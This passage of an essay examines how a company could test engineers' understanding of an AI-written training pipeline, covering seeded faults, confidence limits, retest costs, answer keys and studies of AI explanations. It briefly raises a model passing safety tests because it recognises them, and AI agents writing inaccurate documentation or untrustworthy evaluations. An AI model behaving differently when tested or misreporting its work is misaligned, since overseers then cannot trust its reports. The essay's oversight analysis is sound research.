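Some complicated components will still be worth keeping, and the company could justify the remaining danger as residual risk, as a device maker would. The company could also involve engineers only in risky changes, but they would then see the hardest cases and have less practice with the code, so the company would still have to test them.

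### What twelve faults can show

The pass mark could be modelled on FDA's label test, for example by requiring the lower confidence limit for the catch rate to exceed 90 per cent. Because all five engineers take the test, the uncertainty comes from the choice of faults rather than the choice of people. Another 12 faults might have been easier or harder to catch.

Five engineers and 12 faults give 60 answers, but the answers are not independent. If a fault is hard for one engineer, it is probably hard for the others, who use the same tools and know the same code. For *m* engineers whose answers on the same fault have a correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent answers is roughly the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five engineers and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 60 answers carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

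The table shows what a perfect score would prove. The last column applies the label test's rule that a 90 per cent claim needs at least 36 independent correct answers.

| Correlation between answers on the same fault | Independent answers from 12 faults | Lower limit if nobody makes a mistake | Faults needed for a 90% claim with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 94% | 8 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 88% | 15 |
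| 0.5 | 20 | 83% | 22 |
| 1 | 12 | 74% | 36 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the company could not support a 90 per cent claim even if all five engineers caught every fault. It would need to test 22 faults with no mistakes. The correlation is also a guess, because 12 faults are too few to measure it well and a perfect score gives no information about it.

The claim is even weaker for each task on its own. The engineers should have to pass each critical task separately, just as a label must pass on each primary message. Three faults per task give 15 answers, equivalent to about five independent ones, so a perfect score on a task has a lower confidence limit of 48 per cent.

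These limits also assume that the faults are a random sample of those the agents might introduce, but the testers chose the faults, and an agent may make a mistake that no tester thought of. The test must also not let engineers use one fault to find another. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, participants scrolled between questions to work out the answers, so the researchers put the questions on separate pages.

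A percentage is therefore a poor basis for a decision after one round. The company could instead investigate every missed fault, as FDA does, and set a rule in advance. For example, if two or more engineers miss the same fault, the rule could bar the agents from changing that part of the pipeline until the company has redesigned and retested it.

### Whether each engineer has to pass

Comprehension audits use a team standard, under which one knowledgeable member is enough. That is too weak for approvals in this pipeline, where a single engineer who misses a fault lets it in. Scoring each engineer separately is more useful, although the results are even less certain. The lower confidence limit on the detection rate is 74 per cent for an engineer who catches all 12 faults and about 62 per cent for one who misses a single fault.

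The company could require a second approval, but this would help less than it might expect. Suppose each engineer catches 70 per cent of faults. If their answers were independent, two reviewers would both miss 9 per cent of faults, and all five would miss only 0.2 per cent. If their answers had a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers would both miss about 20 per cent and all five about 11 per cent, under a common statistical model (the beta-binomial). If the company requires two approvals, it should test the engineers in pairs.

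The test should match how the company makes decisions. An engineer who can approve a change or halt a run alone should have to pass the test alone. One who fails can keep reviewing alongside a colleague until a retest, with no effect on pay or promotion.

A team standard is reasonable for wider questions about the design, such as why the pipeline retries a failed run, because an engineer who does not know can ask someone who does. At least two people should be able to answer each of these questions, so that the company still has an answer if one of them resigns. Bodkin and colleagues suggest allowing two months to restore understanding of an important system after an expert leaves. The pipeline in this example would change about eight times in that period, so a shorter deadline would be safer for the parts that the critical tasks depend on.

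### When to test again

A pipeline that changes every week needs limited retests, like those FDA allows for modified devices, and rules that say which changes matter. The company could repeat the relevant part of the test in these cases:

- **A critical component changes.** This covers the filter, the evaluation, the monitors, and the halting and restoring controls.
- **The company starts using a new AI model** to write or review the code. Its mistakes may differ from the old model's, as in the mammography example.
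- **The workload rises** well above the level in the last test, for example by half.
- **An engineer joins or leaves.** A new engineer takes the whole test before approving anything alone.
- **A real fault gets through.** The testers use new faults of the same kind.

Small changes can add up without triggering any of these rules. In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers said they lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often when they worked with AI. So the company could also run a short weekly check, with one new fault based on that week's largest change, and a full test twice a year.

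A full test would take about 170 hours of staff time. Each engineer spends ten hours on it and an observer spends just as long watching, which makes 100 hours for the five. Preparing the changes and exercises takes about 50 hours, and analysing the results takes 20. Running it every week is out of the question, because the five engineers work only about 200 hours a week between them. The mixed schedule is much cheaper:

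| Test | Times a year | Engineers' hours per test | Total staff hours per test | Total staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test, 12 faults | 2 | 50 | 170 | 340 |
| Focused retest, 3 faults | 6 | 10 | 32 | 192 |
| Weekly check, 1 fault | 40 | 2.5 | 7 | 280 |
| All tests | | | | 812 |

The total equals about 8 per cent of the hours the five engineers work in a year. Testers would do most of this work, and the engineers would spend 260 hours, or just under 3 per cent of their time. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) puts ordinary code review at 10 to 15 per cent of developers' time, so testing would add roughly a fifth to that. The estimate depends on keeping focused retests to six a year. If agents changed a critical component every week, these retests alone would take about 1,500 hours. The company could avoid this by releasing changes to critical components together every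 two months.

Over a year, this schedule would use 82 faults, which at a correlation of 0.5 would give about as much information as 137 independent answers. The engineers could then support a 90 per cent claim by catching about 96 per cent of the faults. But the pipeline would have changed about 50 times during the year, so the claim would describe the year as a whole and not the version now running. For the current version, the company would have only the latest weekly checks. A run of misses in those checks would be a reason to hold the next full test early.

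## Writing the answer key when an AI designed the system

Both FDA tests start from an answer key that people wrote. The company's doctors already know the answer when a participant in a label study is asked whether Sally, who is pregnant, may take Drug X. If a nurse in a validation test purges an infusion line without disconnecting it first, the observer knows that this is a mistake. Bodkin and colleagues note that regulators also certify nuclear operators and drug manufacturers, but that those exams cover engineered systems with well-understood principles, whereas AI systems are less understood.

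If AI agents wrote a training pipeline, there may be nobody who can mark an engineer's answers about it. How serious this is depends on the question:

- **Someone knows.** The company decided that test questions must stay out of the training data, and the person who made that decision can explain it.
- **An experiment can settle it.** No one may know what the pipeline does with a run that stops early, but anyone can stop a run and look.
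- **Nobody knows.** A model may pass a safety test because it behaves well or because it has recognised the test, and there may be no way to tell which.

In a comprehension audit, auditors can still ask about things that nobody knows, which could show whether staff recognize the limits of their knowledge. To answer correctly, an engineer should say that there is no known explanation and describe what the company does to limit the danger. An engineer who offers a confident theory should lose marks.

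### Four ways to get the answers

Planting a fault gives testers an answer they can be sure of, as in the five-engineer test, but the score depends heavily on which faults they plant. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models reviewed short Python functions with one planted bug each. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mishandled leap year, in every run. When finding the bugs required knowledge of a particular field, detection by a panel of four models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. In one case, the reviewer flagged a sorting assumption in all five runs, missed the real bug and declared the code correct. Engineers would probably also find textbook faults easier, so a test made of them would inflate everyone's score.

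Planted faults may also be easier to find because they look out of place. In earlier studies, researchers trained models to hide a quirk, such as a secret word, and AI agents found it more easily with tools that read the model's internal activity. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave agents three such tools to predict behaviour that had arisen naturally, and none helped. They explain that an implanted quirk seems foreign to the conversation, whereas a natural behaviour is usually caused by an ordinary detail of the request. These studies tested AI agents, so the gap may be larger or smaller for people. A company can reduce the problem by reusing real faults that its engineers have already found and fixed, provided the people taking the test have not seen them.

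A prediction test needs no planted fault. The tester describes a situation, the engineer says what the system will do, and the tester runs the system in that situation to check. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes *forward simulation*, in which a person predicts the output for a given input, from *counterfactual simulation*, in which the person sees one input and its output and predicts what happens when the input changes.

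One of Karvonen and colleagues' cases shows how the second version works. Google's Gemma model described a piece of code containing a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 attempts, its description gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. To test whether the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", caused the mistake, the researchers changed them to "a" and "b" and ran the model another 30 times. The mistake occurred only once, so the original names had caused it.

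A model's answers vary from run to run, so the researchers set thresholds for the answer key. They counted a change as mattering if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as not mattering if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. They left out changes in between, which makes the key clear but omits the borderline cases.

A good score on such a test shows that someone can anticipate the system, but not that she would object to what it does. An engineer might correctly predict that the pipeline fills in missing scores with the median and see nothing wrong with that. People can also score well by always guessing that nothing will change, so the test needs enough cases in which something does.

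Testers can also remove a component and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues traced a model's invented file name to an instruction to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model reported that the file was missing. In a pipeline, the engineer would predict what will happen if the tester switches off a filter.

Removing one component at a time can mislead an engineer when one component backs up another. If two filters both block test questions, switching off either one changes nothing, and the engineer might conclude that neither matters. Removing components in pairs would reveal the overlap, but a pipeline with 20 components has 190 pairs. A halting control also appears useless in any week without an emergency, so the tester has to create an emergency as well as remove the control.

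A formal specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do. A company can use a computer-checked proof to establish that the code meets the specification for every possible input, which no number of test runs can do. The tester can then use the specification as the answer key for questions about what the proof guarantees. Suppose the company proves that no passage in the training data matches a test question word for word. The tester can ask whether the training data could still contain a French translation of a test question. It could, because the specification covers only exact matches. This question tests whether engineers know the limits of the guarantee, but not whether the specification requires the right thing.

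All four methods test only what somebody has thought to ask about. FDA's device test partly escapes this limit, because observers can see participants make mistakes that no analyst had listed. In a partial equivalent for AI models, Karvonen and colleagues ran models on tens of thousands of requests and had another AI flag anything unexpected. They found a case few testers would have listed, in which a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline, apparently because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". But this kind of search finds only what the second AI recognises as odd, in the requests that someone chose to run.

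Engineers could also add questions, each naming a way the pipeline might fail that is not on the company's list. The tester would then try to produce that failure. If it occurred, the engineer would get credit and the question would go into the next test. This would reward imagination as well as knowledge, but the list would still omit hazards that none of the engineers imagined.

### Whether explanations help

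AI can explain its own work at any length, but experiments give only limited support for expecting engineers who read the explanations to do well.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), an influential early study, reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model simple enough to explain completely. The model's formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the model's predictions. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

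People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overvalued the last apartment in the test, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. They would have done better on a prediction test and worse on a seeded-fault test, so neither test can replace the other.

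Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the model better when they had estimated the price themselves before learning about it.

Language models' fluent explanations of themselves can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. When they also saw the model's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that the model also applied to the new question, and misled people when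 they included a plausible detail that was irrelevant to it. One participant correctly predicted the model's answer about police officers, then switched to the wrong answer after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Working alone, their 27 participants solved 37.0 per cent of visual puzzles correctly. Seeing the AI's answer raised this to 49.8 per cent. Seeing an explanation as well left it at 48.8 per cent, but participants' confidence rose only when the explanation was added.

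The same team found the opposite with logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also read its explanations scored 72.5 per cent, better than the AI itself. This is probably because readers can check a verbal argument against the question more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern. But the people with explanations still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

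Readers who cannot check the argument may do better with one that presents both sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people exam problems in science and mathematics that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The acceptance rates below follow from the study's accuracy figures:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
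|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| The answer and the model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| The answer and a summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only weakly, because acceptance rose mostly for right answers. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. The two-sided version is still the most promising. It reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by about six percentage points, and people accepted more right answers with it than with the answer alone.

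Explanations had different effects on confidence in two other studies. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), explanations raised both accuracy and confidence by about a quarter or more among 20 volunteers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of about 200 people, explanations changed neither confidence nor how much people said they relied on the AI.

Some researchers use language models in place of human participants, which allows much larger studies. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether the explanations of 18 models helped other models predict their answers. They measured the gain as a share of the improvement that was possible:

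gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. By the same formula, the people in Hong and Roth's study gained about 5 per cent. In Mayne and colleagues' study, all five predicting models made a wrong prediction for 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model that gave them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It drove straight, explaining that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

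*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also used language models as readers and got a more negative result. Well-written explanations of energy forecasts did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and meaningless filler text raised the readers' confidence too. Neither study is strong evidence about people. When Hong and Roth gave a language model the same prediction task as their participants, its predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, and on yes-or-no questions coin tosses would match half the time.

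None of these experiments tested engineers on a system they were responsible for. A company that relies on AI explanations should therefore test its engineers with and without the explanations. It should also not treat an engineer's confidence as evidence of understanding.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Some questions for overseers require judgement, such as whether an odd benchmark result justifies repeating the test. Experts often disagree on these questions, which makes it hard to write the key by asking them.

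In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score AI-written proposals for safety research, with four researchers assigned to each group of proposals. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience. They agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher made a judgement with strong confidence after discussion, researchers outside the pair agreed with it 68 per cent of the time.

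For the final benchmark, the team kept 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that ranking 77 per cent of the time. A stricter method of counting gives 83 per cent, but it covers only 50 of the 92 comparisons.

More care would remove some of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues attribute 17 per cent of it to one researcher misreading a proposal and 9 per cent to one not knowing about earlier work. A reader of the LessWrong post *TASTE* calculated that researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, so more time might also help. But rereading the proposal would not settle the 23 per cent that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or the 21 per cent that came from giving different weight to qualities such as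 importance and novelty. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and the average correlation between their scores was only 0.57.

An unreliable answer key makes a 90 per cent pass mark hard to interpret. Suppose every question has two options, one of them correct. If two experts each choose the correct option with probability *q*, independently, they agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 77 per cent implies that each expert is correct about 87 per cent of the time. A candidate who is always correct would score about 87 per cent against a key that one of these experts wrote, and would fail.

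More generally, a candidate who is right with probability *p* has an expected score of *pk* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*) against a key that is right with probability *k*. The last column below applies the label test's rule that a 90 per cent claim requires at least 36 correct answers without a mistake.

| Share of the key that is right | Expected score, candidate always right | Expected score, candidate right 95% of the time | Chance that a candidate who is always right gets 36 out of 36 |
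|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 98% | 98% | 93% | 48% |
| 95% | 95% | 91% | 16% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 2% |
| 87% | 87% | 83% | 1% |

A key with only one wrong answer in 20 would therefore fail most candidates who answered every question correctly. These figures assume that candidates and experts make mistakes independently. An engineer who learned the system from the person who wrote the key may share that person's mistakes and score better than she should.

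It would be fairer to keep the questions on which experts disagree and compare how often an engineer agrees with the experts with how often the experts agree with one another. The 90 per cent mark could then apply only to questions that the company can settle by running the system. If the company dropped the disputed questions instead, few might remain. In the TASTE data, requiring a two-point gap between proposals written for the same prompt raised agreement from 68 to 83 per cent but left only 18 of 58 comparisons. The remaining questions would also probably be the easiest, while an overseer's judgement may matter most on the disputed ones.

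### A key written by AI

If experts are scarce or unreliable, the company could ask an AI to write the key, but the examination could then become circular. Suppose the agent that wrote the pipeline wrongly states in the documentation that the pipeline ignores unfinished runs. The engineers learn this, and an AI-written key marks their answers as correct. Everyone passes, even though the pipeline still chooses unfinished runs.

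Asking several AI models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), AI judges looked for the step where an agent's failed attempt went wrong. One group of judges was biased toward blaming early steps, and the other toward blaming later steps or finding no mistake. An answer key based on their combined answers would depend on how many judges came from each group, and agreement within a group would make the key look more reliable than it was.

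The best reply is that the company can check the answers against what the system does. Suppose the documentation says the pipeline never selects a run that was stopped early. If the tester stops a run early and the pipeline selects it anyway, the documentation is wrong, whatever the AI reported. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, an AI found the odd behaviours, suggested causes and designed the experiments, but the researchers took every answer in their key from the measured results. They did not use the AI's explanations because many were probably partly wrong. A weaker AI might have led to less interesting questions, but the answers would have been just as valid. Each investigation cost about one or two dollars, so a company could afford hundreds.

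This reply works for questions that an experiment can settle, if people can trust the measurement. In the pipeline example, AI also wrote the evaluation that reports the score, so someone has to inspect the raw output or measure it with a tool those agents didn't write.

Experiments also cannot correct a poor choice of questions. An AI might write 200 questions, all with accurate answers, but none about the component it understands least. Karvonen and colleagues used AI judges to decide which experiments made good test items, although their main conclusions held without that filtering. A company could draw components at random and have people choose the questions about the critical tasks.

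The circularity remains where no experiment is possible. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model's account of its own reasoning is unlikely to come from real introspection, and that existing tests cannot establish whether the account is accurate. A model's explanation that it behaved well for good reasons, and not because it suspected a test, should not go into the answer key as fact.

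Bodkin and colleagues let auditors use AI to prepare for an examination but require them to justify their grades from their own understanding. A similar rule would suit the answer key. For each answer, someone at the company should be able to repeat the experiment and explain why its result settles the question. If no one can, the company should leave that question unscored and record it as a gap in its own understanding.
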